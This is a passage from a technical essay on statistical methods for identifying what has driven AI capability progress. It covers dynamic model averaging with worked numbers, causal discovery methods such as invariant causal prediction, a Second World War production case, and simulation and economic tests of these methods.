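0.217 / (0.809 + 0.217) = 0.211 for reinforcement learning

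The compute regression forecasts 11.8 points a year and the reinforcement-learning regression 14.4, each with a standard deviation of 1.9. The DMA forecast is the weighted average, 12.3. The observed pace then turns out to be 15. On a normal curve, the predictive densities at 15 are about 0.05 for compute and 0.20 for reinforcement learning, so the update is

0.789 × 0.05 = 0.0394 and 0.211 × 0.20 = 0.0423

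0.0394 / (0.0394 + 0.0423) = 0.48 for compute

0.0423 / (0.0394 + 0.0423) = 0.52 for reinforcement learning

DMS would have forecast 11.8 this time. Next time it would use only the reinforcement-learning regression, even though the two weights are now almost equal. DMA's next forecast will be close to the midpoint of the two regressions' forecasts.

The weights shift much less if the analyst assumes the data are noisier. With a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1.9, the same two forecasts have densities of 0.072 and 0.099 at the observed value, and the compute regression keeps 73% of the weight.

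DMA can also show how much of the forecast's uncertainty comes from not knowing which regression is right. Before the observation, each regression's forecast has a variance of 1.9², or 3.6. The disagreement between the two forecasts adds 0.789 × 0.211 × (14.4 − 11.8)², or 1.1, which is 24% of the total. DMS leaves out this part, so its margin of error is too narrow.

### How forgetting builds up

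If α is 1, the weights stay at 0.80 and 0.20 before the observation, and the update gives 0.50 and 0.50. Forgetting has moved the result by only two percentage points. Its effect is much larger after a long run of evidence for one regression, as a formula from Raftery and colleagues shows. Let B_t be the ratio of the two regressions' predictive densities at date t. If the two started with equal weights, then after n observations

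log(weight of regression 1 / weight of regression 2) = log B_n + α × log B_n−1 + α² × log B_n−2 + …

With α = 1, past forecasts keep their full weight, so a regression that forecast well for years builds up a lead that takes years to undo. Suppose 100 observations each favour the compute regression by 2 to 1, and then the relationship changes and each new observation favours the reinforcement-learning regression by 4 to 1. The reinforcement-learning regression takes the lead after 51 new observations under static averaging (α = 1), but after only eight with α = 0.95.

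The table repeats the calculation for an initial run of 17 observations, the length of the frontier series. It also gives the effective number of observations, which is the sum of the weights 1 + α + α² and so on.

| Forgetting factor | Effective number of observations, out of 17 | New observations needed to overturn a run of 17 | New observations needed to overturn a run of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
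| 1 | 17 | 9 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 15.7 | 8 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 11.6 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 8.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 4.9 | 2 | 2 |

With a forgetting factor of 0.99, DMA barely discounts older observations in so short a series, so it behaves much like the static method. With a factor of 0.95, it adapts faster, but its estimates are based on the equivalent of 11.6 observations.

The same arithmetic applies to the forgetting factor inside each regression. If a regression has a single constant coefficient and little prior information, a factor of 0.95 widens the coefficient's margin of error by 21%, and a factor of 0.80 widens it by 87%. The regression with all five drivers and an intercept has six coefficients, so at 0.95 it has fewer than two effective observations for each. At 0.80 it has fewer effective observations than coefficients, and the estimates depend mostly on the prior.

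Forgetting also limits how much weak evidence can accumulate. Regressions on drivers that have grown together give similar forecasts, so each observation may favour one regression over the other by only 1.1 to 1. After 17 such observations, the static method gives odds of 5 to 1. With α = 0.95, the odds are 3 to 1, and more such observations can never raise them above 6.7 to 1. Raftery and colleagues cite a convention that odds below 3 to 1 are worth no more than a bare mention.

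### Forgetting factors and starting values

Raftery and colleagues set both forgetting factors to 0.99 and found that values between 0.97 and 0.995 made little difference. In a long series, a factor of 0.99 is equivalent to using about the last 100 observations. Their mill recorded a sample every four centimetres, so 100 samples covered four metres of a strip about 750 metres long. In the frontier series, 100 observations would require 100 record-setting models, so the mill's results give no particular reason to use 0.99 here.

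Economists disagree about which factor matters more. Catania and Nonejad report that values of α between 0.98 and 1 generally give similar results, and that the factor for the coefficients matters more. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series*, find that DMA's performance depends strongly on α. The results may differ because the studies averaged different kinds of forecasts. In one of Bernaciak and Griffin's simulations, each forecaster assumed a fixed average level for the series, while the true level jumped repeatedly. The combined forecast could follow the jumps only by changing the weights. When each regression can revise its own coefficients, α matters less.

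Catania and Nonejad average over a grid of forgetting factors for the coefficients instead of choosing one. They treat each combination of a predictor set and a forgetting factor as a separate candidate, and give more weight to candidates that forecast well. This is sensible for a long series. But 32 predictor sets and 11 factors from 0.90 to 1.00 give 352 candidates for only 17 observations, and many of the candidates will forecast about equally well. It may not even be possible to distinguish changing coefficients from changing noise using the data. In small simulations, Catania and Nonejad could reproduce the same movement in the coefficients with different pairs of forgetting factors, one for the coefficients and one for the noise variance.

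The starting values for the coefficients also matter. Suppose the reinforcement-learning predictor equals 1, the noise variance is 16, and the analyst's prior for the coefficient has a standard deviation of 5. The first forecast then has a standard deviation of 6.4. If the analyst sets the prior's standard deviation to 50 to express less knowledge, the forecast's standard deviation rises to 50.2. Even if the observation matches the forecast exactly, the wider prior makes its predictive density almost eight times lower. A seemingly cautious prior can therefore nearly remove a driver from the average after a single observation.

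Forgetting gradually reduces this penalty. With α = 0.95, the factor of eight shrinks to about 2.5 after another 16 observations. The static method keeps the full penalty, and Steel warns that the weights in Bayesian model averaging stay sensitive to the priors no matter how large the sample is. Catania and Nonejad find that different priors give similar DMA results after about 100 observations, far more than the frontier series has.

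Some drivers were absent or negligible when the series began. For example, an analyst can code reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks as zero before 2024. Until then, a regression makes the same forecasts with or without it, so neither version gains weight relative to the other. But the filter keeps increasing the variance of the unused coefficient. With a forgetting factor of 0.80, that variance grows 2.4-fold over the four steps before o1-mini. When reinforcement learning first takes a positive value, the regressions that include it make wide forecasts and therefore start at a disadvantage.

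When Raftery and colleagues flatten the weights, they also add a small constant to each one, 0.001 divided by the number of regressions, so that an odd observation cannot push a weight to zero. With 32 regressions, this raises a weight of one in a billion to about three in 100,000 at every step, so the regression can recover much sooner. Bernaciak and Griffin use a constant of 10⁻²⁰ and note that many later papers and software packages omit the constant.

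Even a constant that small can matter. In the simulation with the jumping level, static averaging had a mean log score (the average logarithm of the predictive density, where higher is better) of −4.34, because it quickly settled on one wrong forecaster. DMA with α = 1 scored −0.80. Without the constant, the two methods should be identical, so the constant appears to account for the whole gap. When comparing two DMA results, it helps to check whether both used it.

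### Large numbers of regressions

Each additional predictor doubles the number of regressions, so ten predictors require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million. According to Catania and Nonejad, standard software can handle about 1,000 to 3,000 combinations. Their program runs up to 133 times faster, which allows about seven more predictors.

Six AI drivers give only 64 regressions, which any laptop can handle. But the number grows quickly if the drivers act with a delay. Including each driver's growth in the current quarter and the previous two would give 18 predictors and 262,144 regressions.

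Raftery and colleagues suggest limiting the computation with Occam's window, in which the analyst updates only the best regression and those with weights close to it. Regressions that fall below the threshold become inactive, but the analyst checks them from time to time and brings back any that have begun to forecast well. Onorante and Raftery later developed a dynamic version, which chooses the active set anew at each date. Catania and Nonejad object that this version assumes the best regressions do not change too quickly, which is a poor assumption for financial data and some monthly economic data.

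The same objection applies to AI. In early 2024, a regression based on some new training method might have had little support in the data, and Occam's window could have made it inactive just before it became useful. With only a few dozen regressions, an analyst can avoid this risk by keeping them all.

### Loss discounting

Bernaciak and Griffin's loss discounting framework generalises DMA in two ways. It allows scores other than the predictive density, and it lets the forgetting factor change over time. Each regression gets a score S_t for its forecast at date t, and the scores lose weight with age:

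discounted score = S_t + α × S_t−1 + α² × S_t−2 + …

Each regression's weight is the exponential of its discounted score, divided by the sum of these exponentials across all regressions. If the score is the log predictive density, the result is ordinary DMA. A government more worried about underestimating AI progress than overestimating it could use a score that penalises underestimates more heavily. The regressions that best serve that purpose would then get the most weight, but the analyst could no longer read the weights as probabilities that a regression is right.

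Bernaciak and Griffin add a second layer to let the forgetting factor α vary. They run DMA with each of several values of α, then score the resulting average forecasts and combine them in the same way, with a separate forgetting factor for the second layer. Averages with a low α do better and gain weight after a sudden change, and the weight moves back to those with a high α in calm periods.

The simulation had 20 forecasters and a true level that jumped between −1, 0 and 1 over about 2,000 periods. Ordinary DMA had mean log scores from −0.80 to −0.49, depending on α. The two-layer version scored between −0.49 and −0.42 at every reported setting of the second factor. The main gain is that a bad choice of forgetting factor does less harm. However, the second layer needs enough data to identify which values of α work, and 17 observations with perhaps one large change among them would provide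 little evidence. In a study of American inflation with only four competing models, the two-layer version did not improve on DMA.

Neither version can forecast outside the range of the regressions it averages. In the worked example, the two forecasts were 11.8 and 14.4 and the observed pace was 15, so no set of weights could have produced the correct forecast. Averaging therefore cannot predict an acceleration that none of the regressions predicts.

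Methods of this kind also set their weights almost entirely by past performance, as Luo, Kang and Luo (2025) point out in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*. They add a diversity term, which gives more weight to forecasts that differ from the others. In one of their simulations, the true model was not among the candidates. A method without the diversity term wrongly identified one candidate as the true model, while theirs gave higher weights to the two that performed best.

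### Interpreting inclusion probabilities

Suppose an analyst considers only compute and reinforcement learning as predictors, which gives four regressions. At some date their weights are 0.05 for the regression with neither predictor, 0.40 for compute alone, 0.35 for reinforcement learning alone, and 0.20 for both. The inclusion probability of compute is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, and that of reinforcement learning is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. Neither probability stands out, but the regressions with at least one of the two predictors hold 95% of the weight. There is therefore strong evidence that at least one of them improves the forecasts, but hardly any evidence about which. This pattern is likely whenever two drivers have grown together, and a chart of separate inclusion probabilities would not show it.

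With equal starting weights, every predictor begins with an inclusion probability of 50%, so a value near 50% may mean that the data contain no information about that predictor. Forgetting also pulls the probabilities back towards 50%. With a single candidate predictor and α = 0.95, for example, ten uninformative observations reduce an inclusion probability of 90% to 79%. On a chart, this decline would look as if the driver were losing its effect.

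Giving every regression equal weight favors drivers that have several measures. If an analyst includes three measures of compute (such as chips, arithmetic operations and spending) and one of reinforcement learning, there are 16 possible regressions. Fourteen contain at least one measure of compute, and eight contain reinforcement learning. Before seeing any data, the analyst has therefore assigned an 87.5% probability that compute belongs in the equation and a 50% probability that reinforcement learning does. A diversity term like that of Luo and colleagues might reduce the weight of near-duplicate regressions, but choosing one measure for each driver is simpler.

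A driver's inclusion probability reflects whether including it improves the forecasts, not how large its effect is. Suppose training compute grew at a constant rate and accounted for most of the progress. The intercept could reproduce its constant contribution to the pace of progress. Regressions without compute would then forecast as well as those with it, so its inclusion probability would stay around 50% or fall below that. Conversely, a driver with a tiny effect can have an inclusion probability near 100% if the data are precise enough to show that it improves the forecasts.

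DMA produces an average coefficient for each predictor, which is closer to an effect size, but a coefficient's meaning can differ between the regressions being averaged. In the regression with compute alone, the coefficient on compute also includes the effect of any driver that grew with compute. In the regression with both compute and reinforcement learning, it is supposed to measure the effect of compute with reinforcement learning held fixed. Steel's formula for averaging a quantity over regressions requires the quantity to have the same interpretation in all of them, and the coefficient on compute does not.

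An inclusion probability is also not the probability that a predictor is a cause. The weights add up to 1 over the regressions the analyst listed, even if all of them leave out the true cause. In that case, the listed predictor that tracks the missing cause most closely will tend to have a high inclusion probability. A predictive driver such as the growth of chip sales can therefore have a high inclusion probability without being a causal driver. The calculation cannot distinguish the two kinds of driver because it uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.

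## When a changing relationship reveals a cause

The models described so far can show that a coefficient has moved, but not why. A driver's causal effect may have changed, or it may have stayed the same while something else shifted. Some causal inference methods instead look for relationships that stay constant while the inputs change, and treat those as candidates for cause and effect.

### Why a coefficient can move when no effect has changed

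One reason a driver's estimated effect can change is that the analysis omits another driver. Suppose a unit of growth in training compute and a unit of growth in reinforcement learning each add 4 points to the pace of progress in every period, but an analyst has data only on compute. While reinforcement learning grows by half a unit for each unit of compute, the regression coefficient on compute is 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. If developers then expand reinforcement learning by two units for each unit of compute, the coefficient doubles to 4 + 2 × 4 = 12, even though compute's own effect is still 4 points.

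A missing interaction can do the same. Suppose ten times more run-time compute adds 1 point to a model's score, plus 3 points for each unit of reinforcement learning the model has had. A regression without the interaction gives run-time compute a coefficient of 1 when fitted to models without reinforcement learning and 4 when fitted to models with one unit of it. (Algorithms that work better at larger scale would shift the coefficient on training compute in a similar way.) The effect of run-time compute arguably did change, since longer answers now help more. But a regression that included the product of the two inputs would have constant coefficients, and it could predict what happens if developers cut back on reinforcement learning.

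The outcome may also come to measure something different. Suppose, for simplicity, that the ECI is a weighted average, and that reinforcement learning adds 10 points to coding ability and 2 points to everything else. If coding benchmarks have a quarter of the weight, the index rises by 4 points. If Epoch AI adds more coding benchmarks until they have half the weight, the same training raises the index by 6 points.

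Finally, people may act on the forecast. The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976, is that relationships estimated under one policy can stop holding under another because people adjust their behaviour. For example, if a regression suggested that training compute drives most AI progress, a government might cap the compute of each training run. Developers would then put more money into reinforcement learning, run-time compute and data, so progress would slow less than the coefficient implied. The regression had measured how progress moved with compute while developers were free to expand all of these inputs at once.

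### Invariant causal prediction

If a regression contains all the direct causes of an outcome, its coefficients should stay the same when those causes start to behave differently. Suppose capability growth equals compute growth plus noise with a variance of 1. Regressing capability growth on compute growth gives a slope of 1, however much compute growth varies. But the slope of the reverse regression, of compute growth on capability growth, rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the variance of compute growth rises from 1 to 4.

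Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this observation into a method. It needs data from several environments, which are groups of observations collected under different conditions, such as separate periods. They assume that in every environment e

Y_e = μ + X_e × γ + ε_e

where Y is the outcome, X the predictors, μ a constant, γ the coefficients and ε the noise. The predictors can behave in any way in each environment. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise must be the same in all of them.

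The method tests every possible set of predictors to see whether a single regression on that set fits all the environments. It discards the sets that fail and reports only the predictors that appear in every surviving set. If the assumptions hold and the tests are run at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that the reported predictors include no false causes.

In one example, from experiments that switched genes off, one gene's activity varied much more in the altered cells than in the unaltered ones. The empty set of predictors therefore failed the test. The two groups no longer differed significantly after adjustment for a second gene's activity, so the second gene remained a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

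With five AI drivers, there are 32 sets to test. If only {compute, reinforcement learning} and {compute, data} pass, the method returns compute, the driver they share. If {compute} and {reinforcement learning} both pass, they share no driver, so the method returns nothing. This is likely when drivers have grown together. Dynamic model averaging would instead have divided the weight between them.

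The researcher still has to define the environments. Splitting the ECI series in 2024 because scores jumped then would use the outcome to choose the environments. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) warn that estimating the environments from the data first can invalidate the statistical guarantee. Their version needs no predefined environments, because it compares many blocks of time or looks for smooth changes, and adjusts for the number of comparisons.

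They tried it on the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc, using monthly data from January 1999 to January 2017 and nine possible causes. Three of their five tests picked out the Swiss central bank's foreign currency investments and Swiss GDP, both of which make economic sense. The regressions behind these results also included the previous four months of all ten variables, which adds 40 terms. The other two tests were too weak to find anything even with 217 months of data, and the frontier series has only 17 steps.

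The method also has trouble with feedback. Better AI models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, and they help researchers find better algorithms. Peters and colleagues assume that no feedback loop passes through the outcome. Pfister and colleagues can handle feedback that takes at least one period by including past values, but each added lag uses up data. Hidden variables that affect both the predictors and the outcome also cause difficulty. Pfister and colleagues can still identify causes in that case under further assumptions, though some may be indirect.

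When the causal effects themselves change, the assumption that γ is the same in every environment fails. Pfister and colleagues expect the tests to reject every set then, so the method reports no causes. This protects against false claims, but the method is unsuitable for the main question here because it can identify drivers whose behaviour changed while their effects stayed constant, but not drivers whose effects changed.

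The method also reports nothing when the inputs hardly changed, because the empty set then survives. An analyst can tell the two situations apart by checking which sets survived, but in a short series the tests are so weak that most sets will survive either way.

The analyst can partly solve this problem in two ways. If an interaction explains the change and the analyst can measure both inputs, adding their product as a predictor makes the coefficients constant again. The analyst can also apply the method within a single regime, but the frontier series has only 12 steps after o1-mini, and these would still have to be divided into environments.

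### Methods that allow the effects to change

In *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019), Huang, Zhang and colleagues allow for causal effects that grow, shrink or disappear over time. They add the date as an extra variable. If a variable still depends on the date after they account for the other variables, they conclude that the process generating it has changed.

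Huang and colleagues then use the changes to work out which variable is the cause. They look for the causal direction in which the behaviour of the supposed cause and its effect on the other variable change independently. This can work even when both change. In the compute example, the variance of compute growth changed while its effect on capability stayed the same. In the reverse regression, the variance of capability growth and the slope changed together.

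Their main assumptions are:

- Any hidden common cause is a smooth function of time, so the date can stand in for it.
- Variables that are statistically independent have no causal link, which rules out effects that exactly cancel.
- The processes that generate different variables change independently, apart from changes that a hidden common cause explains.
- The observations are a random sample.

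The frontier series violates the last assumption because it includes only models that set a record. The assumption of independent change is also doubtful, since a new training method can alter the effect of compute and lead developers to buy more of it at the same time. And because most AI inputs have grown steadily, controlling for the date removes most of the variation that could reveal their effects. Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, brain scans and stock prices.

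*Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (Saggioro, de Wiljes and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that sorts the dates in a time series into a few regimes, each with its own causal links. The algorithm starts by assigning the dates to regimes at random. It then estimates the causal links within each regime, reassigns each date to the regime whose links best predict that date's data, and repeats these two steps. The analyst chooses the number of regimes and limits how often they can switch. The method assumes that causes act with a delay, that there are no hidden common causes, and that each regime lasts a while.

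The algorithm was tested on 100 generated series of 3,000 steps for each of several kinds of change. When a link changed direction, sign or delay, the algorithm put 3 to 6% of the steps in the wrong regime. When only the strength of a link changed, from 0.8 to 0.1, it put 43% in the wrong regime. With two regimes of similar length, random guessing would get about 50% wrong.

Most accounts of AI progress describe a change in the strength of an effect. Compute, for example, still helps, but more or less than before. In the same simulations, the average error in the estimated effects fell from 120% to 10% when Saggioro and colleagues supplied the true regimes. An analyst could supply the release date of the first reasoning models as a regime boundary, but would probably have far fewer observations than the simulations, which had roughly 1,500 steps per regime.

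A further simulation, with ten variables, had 15,000 steps. The real-world test used 1,740 months of data on Indian rainfall and El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. The algorithm found a regime in which El Niño reduced rainfall, and it assigned 70% of monsoon months (June to September) to that regime. Unlike AI data, the rainfall data returned to the same regime repeatedly, as recession data do, so each new monsoon added evidence about it. In the 3,000-step simulations, even one uninterrupted stretch of a regime lasted 70 to 100 steps, several times the length of the whole frontier series.

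Climate scientists already knew about the monsoon link, so Saggioro and colleagues could check their result against it. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a comment on invariant causal prediction, notes that causal discovery is usually difficult to validate with the data at hand. For AI, the best check would be a change in one input that happened for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

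### Wartime production as a natural experiment

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) found such a change in American military production during the Second World War. Manufacturing costs usually fall as a factory gains experience, measured by its total output to date. But experience and time normally increase together, much as compute and time do in AI. Falling costs can also increase output, because lower prices attract more buyers.

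During the war, demand depended mainly on battlefield needs, and production rose steeply before levelling off or falling. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling, which suggests that total output to date mattered more than the current rate of production.

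The analysis builds on a model by the economist William Nordhaus:

change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log experience)

Here a is the rate at which costs fall with time alone, and b is the effect of experience. Suppose demand would grow at a steady rate d even if prices stayed the same. If the analyst leaves out the time trend, the regression instead estimates

fitted effect of experience = −(a + b × d) / (d + a × ε)

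where ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a is 0.02 a month, b is 0.2 and ε is zero. The fitted effect is −0.6 when demand grows by 5% a month and −0.3 when it grows by 20%. Faster growth alone has halved the coefficient, as can happen with any omitted driver.

Lafond and colleagues included the time trend and used three datasets. The table shows their main estimates and expresses the effect of experience as the fall in cost for each doubling of experience.

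| Data | Series | Correlation of experience with time | Cost reduction per doubling of experience | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 0.81 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.59 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices | 10 (7 in the main regression) | 0.86 | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. The version in the *Journal of Economic History*, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise gives "roughly similar proportions". Other plausible assumptions about how much the factories had produced before the war could raise the share due to time, but only to about 70%.

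The contract prices are the weakest part of the evidence. Each index covers 44 months, more than twice as many observations as the frontier series has. Yet when Lafond and colleagues analysed the supply services one at a time and included a time trend, none showed a statistically significant effect of experience. When they pooled the indices but gave each its own time trend, the estimated effect disappeared. In the labour data, the effect remained under the same check. Even with data from a world war, a single short series was not enough to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and doing so required many products with different production histories.

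The study's measure of experience also reflects the effects of anything that grew with experience, including research, for which the study has no monthly data by product. We therefore cannot tell from the estimates whether workers learned by practice or engineers improved the process. The main regressions also assume that the effects of experience and time stayed constant throughout the war.

### Shocks to AI inputs

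A comparable shock in AI would sharply change one input, for reasons unrelated to AI progress, and would affect some developers more than others. An earthquake at a chip factory or a long delay in connecting a data centre to the grid could reduce some developers' compute. A court ruling could reduce the data available to some developers by barring them from using certain text. A sudden surge of users might force a company to reduce run-time compute per answer by shortening its models' answers.

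Suppose a chip shortage slows the growth of training compute from fivefold to twofold a year at some developers and leaves it unchanged at others. Progress then slows from 15 to 9 points a year at the affected developers and from 15 to 14 at the rest. The shortage therefore accounts for 5 of the 6 points a year lost at the affected developers. Their annual compute growth fell by about 0.4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12.5 points. This comparison requires scores for each developer's models, including those that set no records, because the frontier series has only one record-holder at a time.

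The American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022, are an obvious but flawed natural experiment. The government imposed them partly because it expected AI to advance, so they were not independent of progress. Chinese companies could stockpile chips beforehand or rent computing power abroad, so the size of the shock is uncertain. A shortage also gives developers a reason to work harder on efficient algorithms. If they do, comparing them with unrestricted developers would measure the combined effect of less compute and more algorithmic effort, and would understate the effect of compute alone. Developers also learn from one another's published methods, which would further narrow the gap between the two groups.

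None of the causal studies above analysed a shock to an AI input, though others may have. Even with a clean shock to compute, researchers could measure compute's effect only in the regime in which the shock occurred. To show that the effect changed when reasoning models arrived, they would need one such shock before September 2024 and another after it.

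## Tests on simulated and economic data

Nobody can check an estimate of what drove AI progress against the true answer, so the evidence on how far to trust these methods has to come from other fields. In a simulation, a researcher chooses the coefficients, generates data from them and checks whether the method recovers them. With real economic data, nobody knows the true coefficients, so researchers compare the method's forecasts with what happened next. A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, because the regression that forecasts best may leave out a real driver.

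### A real driver that makes forecasts worse

Lavine, Lindon and West (2020), in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*, simulated an outcome from two drivers, each of which took the value 1 or −1 at random at every date. The first driver's coefficient changed rapidly and the second's was fairly steady. The four candidate regressions all had an intercept and included neither driver, only the first, only the second, or both. They used the first 30 observations to set the priors and the next 100 to score the forecasts.

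Lavine and colleagues weighted the four regressions in two ways. The first was based on how well each regression forecast the next observation, with a forgetting factor of 0.98. They call this Bayesian model averaging, but the forgetting makes it work like DMA. The second, adaptive variable selection, was based on how well each regression forecast 25 observations ahead. Under the first method, the top-weighted regression almost always included the first driver, except when that driver's coefficient was close to zero. Under adaptive variable selection, the top-weighted regression never included that driver.

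A driver that equals 1 or −1 shows why. Leaving the driver out of a forecast adds the square of its coefficient at the date of the outcome to the squared error. Including it adds the square of the coefficient's change between the forecast and the outcome. If the coefficient is 2 today and will be 1.9 at the next observation, leaving the driver out adds 3.61 and including it adds 0.01. If the coefficient will be −1 in 25 observations, leaving the driver out of a forecast for that date adds 1 and including it adds 9.

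Lavine and colleagues found that adaptive variable selection forecast better at every horizon from 1 to 25 observations, although its weights were chosen for the longest one. This is a single constructed example, so the size of the gain means little, but it shows that a forecaster can be right to ignore a real cause. If a long-range forecast of AI progress gave reinforcement learning a low inclusion probability, its effect might be small, or it might change too quickly for today's estimate to be useful in two years. The simulation also made forecasting easier by taking the drivers' future values as given, whereas someone forecasting AI progress would have to predict the growth of compute too.

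The same study tested both methods on monthly American data from 1991 to 2016 for inflation, consumption and the yield on ten-year government bonds. Each series had 37 to 39 potential predictors, mostly past values of the three series. After five years of training data, 252 months remained for scoring. Adaptive variable selection gave better forecasts 24 months ahead, and the DMA-like method gave better ones a few months ahead. For inflation, adaptive variable selection favoured values from 12 months earlier, while the DMA-like method favoured the previous month's. When Lavine and colleagues expanded the test to seven series, adaptive variable selection had its largest lead during economic upheavals.

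An inclusion probability is therefore specific to a forecast horizon. Ordinary DMA scores each regression only on how well it forecasts the next observation. In the frontier series, that observation is the next record-setting model, recently about two months away. Inclusion probabilities from ordinary DMA would therefore be weak evidence of which drivers help to forecast AI progress over several years.

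### How well the methods recover known coefficients

Koop and Korobilis tested their method, which gives each predictor a switch at every date, on series of 100, 200 and 500 observations with 50, 100 or 200 predictors. They generated 100 datasets for each combination. One predictor mattered throughout, three mattered for part of the time, and the rest never did. The table gives some of the squared errors in the estimated coefficients, averaged over dates and predictors and then summed over the 100 datasets. It compares their method with the 2017 spike-and-slab process method and with one that lets all the coefficients drift without selecting any predictors.

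| Observations | Predictors | Switch at each date | Spike-and-slab process | Drift without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.019 | 0.147 | 4.613 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.047 | 0.256 | 5.825 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.203 | 0.419 | 7.979 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.536 | 1.915 | 14.628 |

With 100 observations and 50 predictors, letting every coefficient drift without selection gave an error 39 times as large as the new method's. Koop and Korobilis caution that the 2017 method might do better with other priors, so its middle ranking is tentative.

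Cutting the data from 500 observations to 200 multiplied the new method's error by 2.5, and cutting it from 200 to 100, the shortest length Koop and Korobilis tested, multiplied the error by more than four. The averages also make the last row, with 200 predictors, look better than it is, because nearly all of the coefficients are truly zero and a method that shrinks towards zero estimates those easily. Summed over all predictors, the error with 200 predictors is more than ten times the error with 50.

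Kowal and colleagues tested their dynamic shrinkage prior on 100 simulated datasets, each with 200 observations and 20 predictors. Seventeen predictors had no effect. The intercept stayed at 2, and one coefficient moved in steps from 0 to 2, back to 0, down to −2 and back to 0. Another drifted for the first 100 observations and was zero after that. Their prior estimated the coefficients more accurately than four rival priors. Regressions with constant coefficients did so badly that the researchers left them out of the charts. Results were similar when each predictor's values depended on its own past values.

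These conditions were favourable. The stepwise coefficient kept each value for 40 observations, more than twice the length of the frontier series. Each step was roughly four times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with 1.75 times in the earlier example of the frontier slope. Kowal and colleagues also fitted four kinds of curve to series of 128 points with even less noise. On curves with sudden changes, their prior did much better than the alternatives, and its margins of error were narrower but still contained the true value about as often as they should. The methods differed little on the smoothest curve. This prior is therefore most useful if AI progress comes in jumps.

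Only Hardy and Korobilis tested series as short as 50 observations. Their simulation of regimes and thresholds compared a random walk with the adaptively-varying model, whose coefficients follow observed signals. Useless signals did more relative harm in longer series. With 20 signals of pure noise, the adaptively-varying model's error was 32 to 48% larger than the random walk's at 50 observations and 125 to 219% larger at 200, probably because the random walk's estimates improve with extra data while the noise signals stay useless.

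Informative signals helped at every sample length, provided there were enough of them. With 40 informative signals and 200 observations, the model's error was 35 to 76% smaller than the random walk's, a larger gain than at 50 observations. With 20 signals and 50 observations, the model improved on the random walk for two of the four coefficients and did slightly worse for the other two. For AI, even 20 informative signals would be hard to find. These figures are all relative to the random walk, so the model's error can still be large if the random walk did badly, as it may well do with 50 observations.

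### Dynamic model averaging on economic series

Raftery and colleagues developed DMA for a rolling mill, an unusually easy setting. A single strip gave about 18,750 observations, and each new one arrived almost at once, so any mistake could be corrected quickly. Economists have a few hundred observations at best and wait a month or a quarter for each new one.

*Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (Koop and Korobilis, 2009; journal version 2012) applied DMA to quarterly US inflation. DMA forecast substantially better than a random walk or an ordinary regression re-estimated every quarter. It also beat regressions that used a fixed set of predictors but let their coefficients change. The most useful predictors differed from one period to another.

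Other economists have found the same instability. James Stock and Mark Watson reported in 2003 that predictors that work in one period often fail in the next. Beckmann and Schüssler (2014) used a Bayesian version of DMA to predict investment returns and found that economic predictors helped only "within very limited periods". This instability is the reason to use DMA, but it also limits the method, because by the time a predictor has a high weight, it may be about to stop working.

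DMA did less well in a later comparison, when Koop and Korobilis tested it and other methods against their switching method on American inflation. The data covered four price indices over 236 quarters, from 1960 to 2018. Koop and Korobilis made their initial estimates from the first half of the data, then forecast each quarter from the third quarter of 1989 on, adding one observation at a time. DMA could select from five factors that summarise 443 economic series. The benchmark was an autoregression with constant coefficients, which predicts inflation from its last two values.

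The table gives the mean squared forecast error as a ratio to the benchmark's, so values below 1 are improvements. The first number in each cell is for DMA, and the second is for a drifting autoregression, which uses only past inflation but lets the coefficients and the noise variance change over time.

| Price index | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
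| GDP deflator | 0.84 / 1.04 | 0.79 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.83 |
| Consumer spending deflator | 1.14 / 1.10 | 1.13 / 1.04 | 1.02 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.57 |
| Consumer prices | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.57 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.17 / 1.00 | 1.23 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.48 |

DMA beat the simple autoregression in 11 of the 16 cases and lost in five. It beat the drifting autoregression in only four, tied once and lost in 11. The drifting autoregression was better for every index at eight quarters ahead. Much of DMA's advantage over the simple autoregression therefore seems to come from letting coefficients change, and little from choosing predictors. When Koop and Korobilis scored the forecasts by predictive density, which also accounts for the margin of error, the drifting autoregression won 15 of the 16 comparisons.

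DMA did protect the forecaster from poor predictors. A regression with the same five factors and constant coefficients had more than twice the benchmark's error in some cases, and DMA had a lower error than that regression in 15 of 16 cases. But leaving the factors out altogether would usually have reduced the error further. For AI, the corresponding benchmark is a drifting trend without compute, data or other drivers. If a regression with drivers cannot beat that trend, its inclusion probabilities are weak evidence of what caused the progress.

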